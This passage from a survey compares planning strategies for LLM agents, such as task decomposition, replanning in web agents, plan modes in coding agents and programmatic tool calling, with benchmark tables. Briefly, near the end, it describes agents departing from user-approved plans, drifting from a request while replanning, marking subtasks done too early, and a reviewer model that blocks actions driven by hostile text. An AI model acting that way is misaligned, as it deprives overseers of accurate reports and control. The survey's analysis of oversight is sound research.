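| Robotouille, synchronous | 12.0% | 38.0% | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| Robotouille, asynchronous | 2.0% | 24.0% | 14.0% | 53.0% |
| ALFWorld | – | 84.0% | – | 91.0% |
| FEVER, checking claims | – | 63.5% | – | 63.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | – | 39.6% | – | 44.8% |

ADaPT did barely better than ReAct on the synchronous recipes and worse on the asynchronous ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to ADaPT's use of separate contexts, which give the executor for one subtask little information about what happened in the others. That information matters when two dishes need the same chopping board. The researchers wrote this version of ADaPT themselves, so another implementation might have done better.

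*TaReD* (2026) raises a different objection to splitting tasks: a subtask can make sense in words without matching anything the agent can do in the environment. ADaPT reduces this risk by describing the executor's skills to the planner, but only if the descriptions are accurate.

### Revising the list after every subtask

ReCAP plans earlier than ADaPT. At each level, the model writes a complete list of subtasks but attempts only the first. If that subtask is an action the environment accepts, the harness carries it out. Otherwise, the model splits it using the same procedure. After each subtask, the harness puts the rest of the list it came from back at the end of the model's input, and the model revises that list. All levels share one conversation, so the agent can see what happened elsewhere in the task.

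This makes ReCAP a hybrid. The Robotouille comparison is the clearest of its kind because it includes a pure full-horizon agent, a pure step-wise agent and a hybrid, all using GPT-4o and limited to one attempt. The hybrid beat both of the others by about 30 points or more.

Extra attempts can't explain this result, but extra model calls might, since ReCAP makes further calls to split subtasks and revise its lists. On the 134 ALFWorld tasks, ReCAP scored seven points higher than ReAct, but it cost $118.40 to run, compared with $37.89 for ReAct.

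The instructions differed too. ReCAP's prompt warns that a kitchen station may be occupied and suggests removing the object underneath, and the harness repeats the rules every ten model calls. The other agents used the benchmark's original prompt. One of ReAct's typical failures was the situation covered by ReCAP's warning: it kept stacking and unstacking an onion on a chopping board that already held a lettuce. On SWE-bench, the ReAct score came from a public leaderboard and a different harness, so the five-point difference there is weak evidence about planning.

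Zhang and colleagues tested variants of ReCAP on a single recipe, a lettuce and tomato cheeseburger. The full system succeeded in 80% of runs. Leaving out the model's earlier reasoning when it returned to a parent task lowered this to 55%. Success fell to 10% with a depth limit of three levels and to 0% with a limit of two. The effect of depth is less informative than it looks, because the agent normally used 3.4 levels on this recipe, so a shallow limit could stop it before it reached actions that the environment would accept.

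None of the variants removed the planning ahead, so the gain could come from the complete list of subtasks or from repeatedly reminding the model of the goal. The most useful addition would be a version that writes only the next subtask but keeps the shared conversation, the reminders and the same number of calls. The reminders are a plausible explanation because periodic reminders of an unchanged plan also helped the coding agents in *From Plan to Action*.

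The result holds with another model. In *HaReCAP*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) reran the comparison with Qwen3.5-27B. ReCAP solved 75% of synchronous and 46% of asynchronous Robotouille tasks, compared with 22% and 6% for ReAct. The gap might be smaller without their 30,000-token input limit, which may have hurt ReAct more because it depends on a long history and has no way to restore an early plan.

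Liu and colleagues also found that much of ReCAP's extra work was trivial. The model often wrote a subtask such as "pick up onion1 from board1" and then needed another call to turn it into the exact command. These calls made up 24% to 46% of all calls in successful runs. HaReCAP replaces them with rules collected from earlier successes, but only when a rule yields exactly one permitted action. This cut token use by 15% to 20% on tasks that both versions solved, and overall success was similar.

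### Letting the agent decide when to split

An agent can also split a task before it fails. In Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *ReAcTree*, every agent chooses among three kinds of move:

A ∪ L ∪ E

Here A contains the actions available in the environment, L contains thoughts, and E contains expansions. In an expansion, the agent writes a list of subgoals and assigns each to a new agent, which can act, think or expand in turn. This forms a tree of agents that grows during the task. ReAcTree starts with one agent, which may work step by step throughout without ever expanding.

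A control-flow node determines how the subgoals combine. A sequence node runs them in order and stops at the first failure. A fallback node runs them in order and stops at the first success, like OR in ADaPT. Despite its name, a parallel node runs all of them one after another, then decides by majority vote whether the group succeeded.

In one test, the agent had to put wine and juice on a coffee table. ReAcTree gave each drink its own branch and used fallback nodes to search room by room. It found the wine in a bedroom, while ReAct kept looking in the kitchen.

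ReAcTree also has an episodic memory, which supplies examples of similar subgoals from past runs, and a working memory, which records where the agent has seen objects. Choi and colleagues gave ReAct the same kinds of memory, although its examples were whole tasks. On 100 household tasks spread over several rooms, ReAcTree solved 61% with Qwen 2.5 72B and ReAct solved 31%. ReAcTree led with all seven models when both methods had both memories. On ALFRED, whose tasks are shorter and confined to one room, its lead in unfamiliar rooms was only about 5 to 7 points with most models.

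Removing the memories shows how much the tree contributes alone:

| Memory | ReAct, 7B | ReAcTree, 7B | ReAct, 72B | ReAcTree, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% | 13% | 31% |
| Object locations only | 6% | 1% | 18% | 47% |
| Examples only | 10% | 18% | 26% | 48% |
| Both | 13% | 37% | 31% | 61% |

With the larger model, the tree helped in every row, so memory doesn't explain the gain. With the smaller model, it helped only when the agent had relevant examples. Without episodic memory, each agent received one fixed example, and the smaller model apparently struggled to follow an example with several levels. Examples of single subgoals are also shorter than examples of whole tasks, so more of them fit within the 5,000-token limit, which favours ReAcTree in the lower rows.

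The researchers also removed types of control-flow node. Setting those results beside the scores for ReAct, with both memories throughout, shows where most of the improvement came from:

| Node types available | LLaMA, 8B | LLaMA, 70B | Qwen, 7B | Qwen, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ReAct) | 16% | 33% | 13% | 31% |
| ReAcTree, sequence only | 18% | 36% | 15% | 46% |
| ReAcTree, sequence and fallback | 28% | 58% | 38% | 61% |
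| ReAcTree, all three | 30% | 58% | 37% | 61% |

Splitting tasks into a sequence of subgoals gained only two or three points over ReAct with three of the four models. Adding fallback nodes gained another 10 to 23 points, so these models benefited more from an organised way to try alternatives after a failure than from the subgoals. The fourth model, Qwen 2.5 72B, gained 15 points from each change.

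Comparing ReAcTree with a ReAct agent that keeps a checklist of unsearched rooms would test whether the tree is necessary for this. Choi and colleagues did not include such an agent, or a version of ReAct with retries. They compared the number of decisions and the running time on 19 tasks that both methods solved with LLaMA 3.1 70B. ReAcTree took 75 decisions and 199 seconds per task, while ReAct took 60 decisions and 109 seconds. They attribute the extra time to the larger number of decisions, but each decision also took about 45% longer with ReAcTree.

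ReAcTree cannot revise a bad set of subgoals, but this caused few of the 39 failures that the researchers examined with Qwen 2.5 72B. Four came from wrong or missing subgoals, 13 from poor searching, and 12 from mistakes in carrying out a subgoal.

All these systems use prompts to tell the model when to split a task. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to train a single model to hand subtasks to copies of itself at every level of the tree.

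### Mixing quick answers and search in a written plan

*System-1.x* (Saha, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) also divides problems by difficulty, but it produces a complete plan before any action and receives no observations while planning. It mixes two methods of writing a plan, so its results don't show whether an agent should alternate between planning and acting.

The names System-1 and System-2 come from the psychological distinction between fast and slow thinking. A System-1 planner writes the sequence of moves directly. A System-2 planner writes out a search, listing possible moves and checking where each one leads before choosing a plan. A controller divides the problem into parts and sends the easy ones to System-1 and the hard ones to System-2. All three components are separately fine-tuned versions of one small model, Mistral 7B.

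The user sets the balance with a number x between 0 and 1. At x = 0 the system uses only System-1, and higher values give more of the work to System-2. The researchers call the version with x = 0.5 System-1.5. To create training data for the controller, they first rank the problems by difficulty and label the easiest fraction, 1 − x, for System-1 alone. In each remaining problem, they look for a stretch covering a fraction x of the known solution that minimises

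h(start, u) − h(u, v) + h(v, goal)

where h measures difficulty and u and v are the ends of the stretch. System-2 gets the stretch between u and v, and System-1 gets the rest. In a maze, h is the number of obstacles in the rectangle between two squares. Suppose an eight-move route has a four-move stretch with five obstacles, with one obstacle in the part before it and none in the part after. The total is 1 − 5 + 0 = −4. A stretch with three obstacles, and two before it and one after, gives 0, so the training data would use the first. The user can also shift the balance after training by making the controller more inclined to choose System-2.

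The researchers counted how many states, such as squares of the maze, each planner examined. They compared System-1.5 with System-2 at the same count by cutting the search off early. On 400 small mazes:

| Planner | Valid plans | States examined |
|---|---|---|
| System-1 | 48.7% | 3.1 |
| System-2, cut off early | 37.2% | 13.6 |
| System-1.5 | 70.4% | 13.6 |
| System-2, complete search | 93.7% | 24.4 |

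The 33-point lead over the shortened search looks impressive, but a search that stops early often produces no plan at all. A fairer test would give some whole problems to System-1 and the others to a complete System-2 search, choosing between them at random. If System-2 received 49% of the problems, the average would be 13.6 states, and the expected success rate would be

0.51 × 48.7% + 0.49 × 93.7% ≈ 71%

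This matches System-1.5, so the maze results give no evidence that it chose hard parts better than chance for the same amount of search.

Saha and colleagues tested a random controller that sent half of the problems to System-2. It produced 70.5% valid plans, compared with 79.5% for a trained controller. The trained controller's score matches that of a version that assigns whole problems, which examined 17.4 states on average. The random controller should examine only about 13.8. If it sent enough problems to System-2 to examine 17.4 states on average, its expected score would be about 79%, leaving the trained controller with almost no advantage.

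The paper also states that System-1.5 beat every alternative at every budget in the maze, but its detailed results show exceptions. With a limit of about five states, 30.5% of System-1.5's plans were valid, a lower share than System-1 achieved with three states. At 24.4 states, System-1.5 reached 92.2%, slightly below the complete search. It reached 96.7% when System-2 solved every part, but this took 27.3 states.

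Dividing the problem was somewhat more useful in Blocksworld, a task of rearranging stacks of blocks. The models trained on plans of up to six moves and were tested on problems that needed seven to ten, so splitting a problem could produce parts of a length they had trained on. At about 30 states, System-1.5 produced 25% valid plans and the shortened System-2 search produced 13%. A random mixture of System-1 and a System-2 search limited to 38 states would be expected to reach about 23%, or roughly five fewer of the 200 problems than System-1.5. At 38 states, System-2 did better, with 27% to System-1.5's 25%.

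## Web agents with a separate planner, executor and replanner

ADaPT and its successors plan in more detail when a step proves too hard. Web agents may also need to change a plan because a click often opens a page the planner has never seen. Many of these agents therefore use a planner to write high-level steps and an executor model to turn them into clicks and keystrokes. A replanner, usually the planner called again, rewrites the remaining steps as the pages change.

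*Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the request "Follow the top contributor of this GitHub project". The planner writes two steps: go to the Contributors section, then identify and follow the top contributor. The plan can't name the person yet because the name appears only after the executor clicks the "Contributors" link. The planner can then add the name to the next version of the plan.

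### AdaPlanner

*AdaPlanner* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) is an early system of this kind for household tasks and simple web pages. A language model writes the plan as a Python program divided into subgoals. Each subgoal ends with an assertion, a line of code that checks whether the agent has achieved it. If an assertion fails, the model receives a short report of the agent's situation and rewrites the plan. In one task, the agent tried to clean a lettuce while standing away from the sink. The new plan added a trip to the sink and resumed at the third step instead of restarting the task.

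Unlike a trigger based on error messages, an assertion can catch silent errors, but only those that the planner thought to test for.

With GPT-3.5, AdaPlanner solved 80.6% of ALFWorld tasks and ReAct solved 47.8%. Plan repair may not explain most of this difference, because AdaPlanner's success fell to 46%, about the same as ReAct's, when Sun and colleagues replaced the code with ordinary language. The evidence for repair is stronger on MiniWoB++, a set of small browser tasks. On nine tasks where the page responds to the agent's actions, AdaPlanner scored 91.1% and RCI, a method that changes only its next action after a failure, scored 81.6%. On 44 tasks without such feedback, AdaPlanner scored 93.2% and RCI scored 92.7%. But the two methods also used different prompts and examples.

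### Reconstructing plans from successful runs

Plan-and-Act trains its planner, and this requires many examples of good plans. A general-purpose model doesn't know how each website works, so the plans it writes often don't fit the site. Erdogan and colleagues therefore produced the example plans by working backwards from successful runs.

They had GPT-4o write new requests similar to those in the training set of WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of the WebArena benchmark. An existing web agent attempted the requests, and another model kept only the runs it judged successful. GPT-4o then read each run, grouped consecutive actions into high-level steps, and recorded which actions belonged to each step. For example, clicking "Reports" and then "Shipping" might become the step of opening the shipping report. To teach replanning, they gave GPT-4o the original plan and the run up to a certain point,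 and it wrote a plan for the rest.

A successful run contains about eight actions, so it provides about eight training examples for the executor but only one for the planner. GPT-4o therefore wrote 10,000 more pairs of requests and plans for the planner, modelled on those from successful runs. It wrote another 5,000 modelled on training examples relevant to the system's failures on a validation set. No agent carried out these 15,000 plans, which make up most of the planner's training data.

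The reconstructed plans also contain hindsight. The planner learns from them where a site's reports are and which menus lead there, and the test tasks use the same sites. Some of the planner's advantage therefore comes from familiarity with those sites. On a new site, another agent would first have to collect successful runs.

### Replanning after every action

After every action, the planner receives the current page, the earlier plans and the actions so far, and writes a new plan. Unlike the version that Huang and colleagues tested, it replans even when nothing has gone wrong, so its commitment length is always 1.

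In one published example, a user asks how long it takes to walk from the Carnegie Museum of Art to a library at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU). A search for "Library at CMU" finds nothing, so the planner changes it to "Library near CMU". The new plan also changes the goal to finding the library closest to the museum, which may not belong to the university. An agent could drift from the request in this way each time it rewrites its plan.

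In another example, the plan serves as a memory. The user wants the number of successful orders in each month of 2022, and the table doesn't fit on one screen. Each time the executor scrolls down, the planner writes the newly visible counts into the plan, which preserves them when the executor discards old page content to save space. However, the last plan records 11 orders for November, while the final answer gives 5, so either the executor copied the number wrongly or the example contains a misprint.

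### No plan, a fixed plan and a replanned one

Erdogan and colleagues tested the planner with three executors on WebArena-Lite's 165 tasks. Both components were versions of Llama-3.3-70B. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, and each row from the third to the sixth adds training data for a planner that writes one fixed plan:

| Planner | Untrained executor | Executor trained on benchmark data | Executor also trained on synthetic runs |
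|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.85 | 36.36 | 36.97 |
| Untrained, fixed plan | 14.21 | 17.16 | 23.63 |
| Trained on the benchmark's plans | 22.42 | 16.36 | 20.60 |
| Plus plans from synthetic runs | 24.24 | 27.28 | 30.30 |
| Plus 10,000 generated plans | 27.10 | 38.18 | 39.40 |
| Plus 5,000 targeted plans | 29.63 | 42.42 | 43.63 |
| Replanning after every action | 44.24 | 48.48 | 53.94 |
| Replanning with written reasoning | – | – | 57.58 |

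With the best executor, the system solved 61 tasks without a planner, 72 with the best fixed plan and 89 with replanning. The 11-task gain from a fixed plan could be due to chance, but the 28-task gain from replanning is much harder to explain by chance. Replanning also beat the fixed plan with all three executors, by 6 to 15 points.

Bad plans from the untrained planner cut the best executor's success rate from 36.97% to 23.63%. A fixed plan helped the trained executors only after the planner had been trained on the 10,000 generated plans.

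However, the replanning row doesn't isolate the effect of replanning. The replanner had additional training data, and the researchers trained it with LoRA, a method that adjusts only a small number of added weights. It also read every new page, so two models examined each page before the agent acted. On a task of eight actions, a fixed plan requires nine model calls, while replanning after every action requires 16. A fairer baseline would give the step-wise agent a second call per action to comment on the page without making a plan. Calling the replanning-trained planner once per task would separate the effect of its training from the effect of its repeated use.

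Adding written reasoning to both components, shown in the final row, raised success by 3.64 points according to the table, or 4.36 according to the paper's text. The researchers didn't add reasoning to the agent without a planner, so the gap between 36.97% and 57.58% overstates the benefit of planning.

Plan-and-Act scored 45.7% with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 48.15% with QwQ-32B on the full WebArena benchmark, which has 812 tasks according to Steel.dev's *WebArena* (2026). Newer systems score much higher, with the top result on Wizwand's *Web Task Automation on WebArena* being 75.7%, for cotomi Act in May 2026. Steel.dev lists OpAgent at 71.6% in an entry it checked in October 2026. OpAgent also has a separate planner, along with components that review progress, summarise it and locate items on the page. Its planner runs on Gemini 3 Pro, so its lead over Plan-and-Act reflects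 a much stronger model as well as any difference in design.

### Replanning without extra training

A cleaner comparison of plans with and without revision comes from Yang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *WebDART*. Their system first divides a task into navigation, extraction of information, and analysis or further action. At each navigation step, the model decides whether to revise the plan and otherwise keeps it. The researchers ran GPT-4o with and without this option on WebChoreArena, a set of long tasks on WebArena's websites:

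| Site | Success, original plan | Success, revisable plan | Steps, original plan | Steps, revisable plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 18.8% | 26.5% | 32.9 | 18.2 |
| Reddit | 19.8% | 20.9% | 25.1 | 21.1 |
| Shop administration | 12.9% | 13.6% | 16.7 | 17.7 |
| GitLab | 9.4% | 11.1% | 23.3 | 21.2 |

The shopping results show a benefit of replanning that an agent would lose if it replanned only after a failure. To find products within a price range, the initial plan might visit every page in a category. That plan works, but a price filter on the first page makes most of the visits unnecessary, and WebDART can revise its plan once the filter appears. The improvements in success on the other three sites are too small to distinguish from chance. Navigation steps on the shopping site fell by 45%, but computation may have fallen by less because the step counts exclude the work of deciding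 whether to replan.

Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026), in *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, found little overall benefit from a new plan at every step. They used 158 WebArena tasks that an agent without a planner had failed in all 25 attempts, five with each of five models. They then ran each planning method five times per task. Success can be split into two parts:

success rate = share of tasks solved at least once × success rate on those tasks

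With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the replanning agent solved 9.5% of the tasks at least once, and the fixed-plan agent solved 5.7%. But the replanning agent succeeded in only 39% of its runs on those tasks, compared with 53% for the fixed-plan agent on the tasks it solved. Multiplying these percentages gives overall success rates of 3.7% with replanning and 3.0% with a fixed plan. The overall rates for Qwen2.5-VL-72B were 2.8% with replanning and 2.1% without, and for GPT-4.1-mini both were 2.1%.

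The replanning agents often got stuck in loops, lost track of their progress or marked subtasks as complete too early. Their greater variety would be more useful to a system that could make several attempts and recognise a successful one. However, the replanning agent was a single model that wrote the plan and chose the action together, while the fixed plans came from a separate planner call. The two setups therefore differed in how they divided roles as well as in when they planned, and Zambrano and colleagues did not test a separate planner that replanned.

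### One new plan after a failure

Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, tested an agent that replans only after a failure. They ran it on 104 live-website tasks, mainly with gpt-5-nano. After the executor works on a subgoal, another model call checks whether the page shows the intended result. If the subgoal still fails after several tries, the planner reads the history and either continues from the last success or starts again. The agent can replan only once per task.

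The planner wrote its plans either in ordinary language or in PDDL, the formal planning language that Huang and colleagues also used. For a PDDL plan, the model writes a list of actions such as `(filter_by_price "low")` and then writes preconditions and effects to fit them. No planning program searches for a solution, so the formal notation doesn't guarantee that a plan will work. It did make plans shorter, with an average of 4.39 steps instead of 5.51. Plans based on human annotations averaged 3.04.

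Aghzal and colleagues had a model compare the generated plans with the human ones. The first four rows show what happened to each human step, and the last shows the share of generated steps with no human counterpart:

| | Ordinary language, before | Ordinary language, after | PDDL, before | PDDL, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect match | 60.6% | 56.1% | 67.7% | 59.0% |
| Split into several steps | 29.5% | 33.8% | 22.7% | 19.6% |
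| Partly covered | 5.7% | 6.1% | 7.4% | 6.9% |
| Missing | 4.2% | 4.0% | 2.2% | 14.5% |
| Generated steps with no counterpart | 29.4% | 35.0% | 15.4% | 15.4% |

Replanned plans resembled the human plans less, yet the agents completed more subgoals and more tasks. For plans in ordinary language, the explanation is that replanning mostly split steps into smaller ones. Perfect matches fell by almost as much as split steps rose. Together, the two categories cover 90.1% of human steps before replanning and 89.9% after, so the new plans cover nearly as much of the human plans as the old ones did. Smaller steps can also be easier to carry out. When an original plan had split a human step that the executor couldn't complete whole, the executor could complete the split version in 68% of cases.

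In the PDDL plans, by contrast, missing steps rose by 12.3 points, which accounts for the entire fall in the other three categories. The published replanning prompt includes an instruction to list only the remaining steps if the model continues from an earlier success. If the PDDL version did the same, steps the agent had already completed would count as missing from the new plan, which would lower the match without making the plan worse.

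Resemblance to a human plan also has limited influence on success, because carrying out the steps is harder than planning them. Even with the human plans, gpt-5-nano completed only 36.4% of tasks. In one case, the executor repeatedly failed to choose a theme park from a drop-down menu, whereas the human plan went to the park's own page. A planner with information about the menu failure could choose another route to the same goal.

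### Could a second attempt explain the improvement?

A second attempt alone could explain some or all of the rise in task success. Replanning happens only after a failure, so it gives the agent another chance at tasks it would otherwise fail. The study has no retry-matched control like the one Oota and colleagues used.

The automatic judge adds to the problem because a second attempt gives it another chance to pass a failed run. It agreed with the researchers on 43 of 50 final results. The rise in completed subgoals is even harder to interpret because the new plan has different subgoals. If an agent completes two of four subgoals and the new plan splits one of the completed ones into three, the rate rises from 50% to 67% with no further progress.

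Gemini 2.5 Flash gained little from replanning. It was also the weakest of the three models at carrying out steps, completing 17.3% of tasks with the human plans. That fits the idea that a new plan can't help an executor that can't follow it, but a weak executor would also gain little from retrying the old plan. To separate the effect of a new plan from the effect of trying again, researchers could let the agent retry its old plan from the same page, with the same history and the same number of further actions.

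### After every action, after a subgoal or after a failure

The largest measured gain came from replanning after every action in Plan-and-Act, but that planner was trained to replan, and its plans also stored information from earlier pages. In agents without such training, Zambrano and colleagues found almost no overall gain, and Paglieri and colleagues found that planning at every step often hurt performance in games. The Plan-and-Act result is therefore weak evidence for adding constant replanning to an agent that has not been trained for it.

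The end of a subgoal is a natural time to check a web plan, since the agent has usually reached a new page. AdaPlanner checks then and rewrites the plan only if something is wrong. The check has to be accurate, because a wrong one either triggers an unnecessary rewrite or lets the agent continue after a failure. The model that judged subgoals for Aghzal and colleagues agreed with the researchers in 41 of 50 cases (82%). At that rate, if errors were independent, a run with four checks would have a 45% chance of getting them all right (0.82⁴).

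Replanning only after a failure needs the fewest planner calls but misses shortcuts such as WebDART's price filter. WebDART avoids this by looking for a reason to replan at every step while keeping the plan by default, but this requires a decision at each step.

A planner can also prepare the executor for surprises. *Plan-and-Act*'s prompt allows conditional steps, such as narrowing a search if it returns too many results. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) includes a version of Plan-and-Act that uses prompts instead of training. Its planner must explain how the executor should adapt if a page looks different than expected. Such instructions could reduce the need for new plans, but they cover only situations the planner can foresee.

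Erdogan and colleagues acknowledge that replanning after every action is slow and suggest letting the executor decide when it needs a new plan. None of these studies compares the three timings using the same trained planner and executor.

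## Planning in deployed agents

Companies that sell agents have had to choose designs without a controlled comparison of when to replan. As of late 2026, two hybrid designs are prominent in their products. Coding agents can write a plan in ordinary language, ask a person to approve it, and then work through it step by step. Other agents write short programs that make many tool calls, and the model sees only what each program returns.

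### Plan modes in coding agents

In plan mode, a coding agent investigates a project and proposes changes before it edits anything. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads files, runs commands to explore the project and writes a plan. It normally can't edit the source code until the user approves. The software developer Armin Ronacher (2025) looked at the instructions behind this mode and found that the model writes its plan to a file, then calls a tool that only signals that the plan is ready for review.

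The user can approve the plan and let the agent work with few interruptions, approve it but review each edit, or send it back with comments. The user can also change the plan directly in a text editor.

GitHub's Copilot CLI works similarly. It asks the user follow-up questions about the scope and design of the work, then shows a plan for review. One benefit, according to GitHub (2026), is catching misunderstandings before the agent writes any code. OpenAI's *Best practices* for its coding agent, Codex, recommends planning first when a task is complex, ambiguous or hard to describe. For longer work, developers can have Codex follow a template called PLANS.md. The file can include sections for progress, surprises and decisions, which the agent updates as it works.

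These agents are hybrids that plan at two levels. The written plan covers the whole job, but the model still reads each result before choosing the next action. Unlike a ReWOO plan, the written plan doesn't replace the model calls for individual steps, and writing it takes extra calls. Its main purpose is to settle what to do before the agent changes anything.

Plan mode is also optional. Claude Code now starts most interactive sessions in "auto mode", in which a second model, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. A session can therefore easily run without an approved plan.

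### Task lists

Some coding agents also keep a task list and update it as they work. According to *The update_plan Tool Goes Opt-In* (2026), an independent developer's account, the model in Codex calls a tool named update_plan to record an ordered list of steps and mark each one as pending, in progress or done.

The list helps the agent keep its place in a long task. When a conversation grows too long, the harness replaces the older parts with a summary, and the agent may then repeat steps it has already done. Codex includes the list in the instructions for writing that summary and for continuing the task afterwards. This also reminds the model of its plan, which may help even if the plan never changes. In experiments by Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, repeating an unchanged plan improved SWE-agent's success.

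Codex's developers turned the tool off by default at the end of August 2026. *Codex CLI v0.152.0* (2026) describes this as the largest behavioural change in the release. Many teams already tracked their work in a system such as Jira, and the model sometimes updated the list, sometimes that system and sometimes both. In automated runs, nobody read the list, but it still used tokens. These practical reasons for the change do not show whether the list made the agent's work better or worse.

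### What plan approval offers an overseer

Plan approval lets a user correct a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it. A user who asks for a faster login page might learn from the plan that the agent intends to replace the whole authentication system. Rejecting one line of the plan takes much less effort than finding and reversing changes in thirty files. Reviewing one plan is also less tiring than approving dozens of commands, which a user may begin to accept without reading.

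This protection depends on the agent following the plan. When the user approves a plan in Claude Code, the session switches from plan mode to another permission mode. If the user chooses auto mode, the reviewing model blocks actions that go beyond the user's request, target unfamiliar infrastructure or appear to come from hostile text the agent has read. An action can pass these checks and still depart from the plan. For example, the agent might fix the login page by a method the user removed from the plan.

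Oota and colleagues found that agents often depart from their plans, and Paglieri and colleagues found that training affects how well an agent follows a person's plans. Current coding agents may follow their plans more closely, and some departures are improvements. An overseer would therefore benefit most from hearing about important departures as they happen.

A task list provides only part of this information, because the model itself marks the steps as done. With update_plan off, Codex doesn't update an approved plan, so the user keeps seeing the original version. Users who want a stronger check can approve edits individually or compare the finished changes with the plan, but both use up some of the time that plan approval saved.

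### Programs that contain many tool calls

An agent can also express a plan as a program. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced CodeAct, a method in which every action is a piece of Python code. The code can call several tools, store their results, repeat a step for every item in a list and choose between steps based on a condition. After the code runs, the model reads the output or error message and writes the next piece. The agent thus commits to several tool calls at a time but can still revise its approach between programs.

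The researchers compared code with two other formats for tool calls, plain text and JSON, a standard notation for structured data. They first tested 17 models on single calls, where code has no opportunity to combine tools. Code was the best format for eight of the models. They then wrote 82 tasks that typically required several tools. The agent had at most ten turns per task. The table gives the success rate and average number of turns for five of the models:

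| Model | Code | JSON | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 74.4% / 5.5 | 52.4% / 7.6 | 53.7% / 7.7 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 67.1% / 6.6 | 56.1% / 7.6 | 45.1% / 8.0 |
| Claude 2 | 54.9% / 7.2 | 39.0% / 8.3 | 29.3% / 8.5 |
| Claude Instant 1 | 20.7% / 8.8 | 31.7% / 8.6 | 24.4% / 8.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 11.0% / 9.1 | 3.7% / 9.8 | 3.7% / 9.8 |

The paper counts code as the best format for 12 of the 17 models, but two of those are ties, one of them between three scores of zero, so code was strictly better for ten. The turn limit probably contributed to code's lead, since an agent that makes one call at a time is more likely to run out of turns. The models are also very old, and developers have since trained newer ones extensively to make direct tool calls.

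*Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) cites a test on BFCL v4, a tool-calling benchmark, in which code matched or beat JSON for 11 of 14 models.

### A loop over ten records

Suppose a user asks which of ten orders are late. The model could write this program:

```
late = []
for order_id in ten_order_ids:
    order = get_order(order_id)
    if order["status"] not in ["on time", "late"]:
        print("Unexpected result:", order)
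        break
    if order["status"] == "late":
        late.append(order_id)
print("Late orders so far:", late)
```

The model writes the whole program in one call, and the program then looks up the orders without calling the model again. In Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, the code pauses at each lookup until the developer's application has fetched the record. The model receives only the program's printed output, which it turns into an answer in a second call.

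Now suppose the seventh order has the status "returned to sender". The program prints that record and stops. The model reads it, decides whether a returned order counts as late, and writes a second program for the last three orders. The full task then takes three model calls:

| How the agent works | Model calls | Records sent to the model, counting repeats |
|---|---|---|
| One lookup per call | 11 | 55 |
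| All ten lookups requested together | 2 | 10 |
| One program, nothing unexpected | 2 | 0 |
| One program, interrupted once | 3 | 2 |

The first row has so many records because the harness resends the growing history with every call. A program doesn't always reduce the number of model calls. In the second row, an agent that can request independent lookups together needs just as few. The program still keeps the records out of the model's input, and it would also reduce calls if each lookup depended on the one before.

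The program returns control to the model early only because it checks for an unknown status. Without that check, it would leave the returned order off the list and finish normally. AdaPlanner's assertions have the same weakness.

Errors are easier to handle because the running code receives the tool's failure message and can respond to it. If a lookup takes longer than about four minutes, the code receives a timeout error, and Claude typically reads it and tries again.

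### Measured effects on tokens and accuracy

Anthropic compared programmatic calling with direct calling in its own tests:

| Task | Tokens or cost | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Project management with 75 tools | About 38% fewer billed input tokens | Accuracy unchanged |
| Customer service, τ²-bench | About 8% higher cost | Scores unchanged |
| Web research, two benchmarks | 24% fewer input tokens | 11% better on average |

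The customer-service tasks need only one or two calls per turn, one after the other, so the program has little to combine and its overhead outweighs the saving. Anthropic also gives an example in which ten direct calls use roughly ten times the tokens of one program that returns a summary. The savings it measured are much smaller, probably because much of an agent's input is not tool results. Anthropic doesn't name the model behind the first two rows. It lists speed as a benefit but gives no measurements of time.

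An independent comparison broadly supports this. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) tested agents on office tasks and found that programmatic calling used fewer tokens than direct calling, with similar or slightly better performance. But agents that used only a shell, the text interface for giving a computer commands, did better on both quality and cost. One shell command can also run several operations, so the result is stronger evidence for simple, general tools than for step-wise planning.

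Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, offers a similar feature called Code Mode, which works with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools. In *Code Mode* (2025), Varda and Pai report that agents can handle more tools, and more complicated ones, when they write code. They suggest that this is because models have seen far more real code than tool calls in training, but they give no benchmark results.

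A later Cloudflare post, Carey's *Code Mode*, reports a 99.9% reduction in input tokens, based on the length of two sets of tool descriptions. Describing each of the more than 2,500 operations in Cloudflare's interface as a separate tool would take 1.17 million tokens. Code Mode replaces them with two tools, one for searching the operations and one for running code, whose descriptions take about 1,000 tokens. Few developers would use the full set as an alternative, since it would not fit in most models' input. The figure also doesn't measure the tokens used to complete a task or the agent's accuracy.

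Carey calls the code "a compact plan", and the plans in the post's example are short. A user asks an agent to protect a website from attacks that flood it with traffic. The agent runs one program to find the relevant operations, another to check their options, a third to list the existing protections and a fourth to fetch their settings. The model reads each program's result before writing the next, so it plans step by step, though each step can contain several operations.

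Cloudflare now turns Code Mode on by default for all its MCP server portals, which give agents access to several tool servers through one address (*Code mode for MCP server portals*, 2026). Such adoption shows that developers find a design workable, but not that a hybrid is more accurate than either pure strategy, since a company may choose a design because it is cheaper, faster or easier to supervise. The measurements above don't show this either, because they compare programs with direct calls and include no agent that writes one complete plan and never revises it.

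### Approval within a program

A program can make many changes before the model or a person sees any result. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* therefore recommends direct tool calls by default for actions that change data or need approval.

Cloudflare's software can instead pause a program partway through. According to Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works*, a developer can mark operations as requiring approval. When the program reaches one, the software pauses it and shows the user the operation and its exact inputs. If the user approves, the software reruns the program from the beginning, using recorded results for operations that have already run instead of repeating them. The program then continues past the approved operation.

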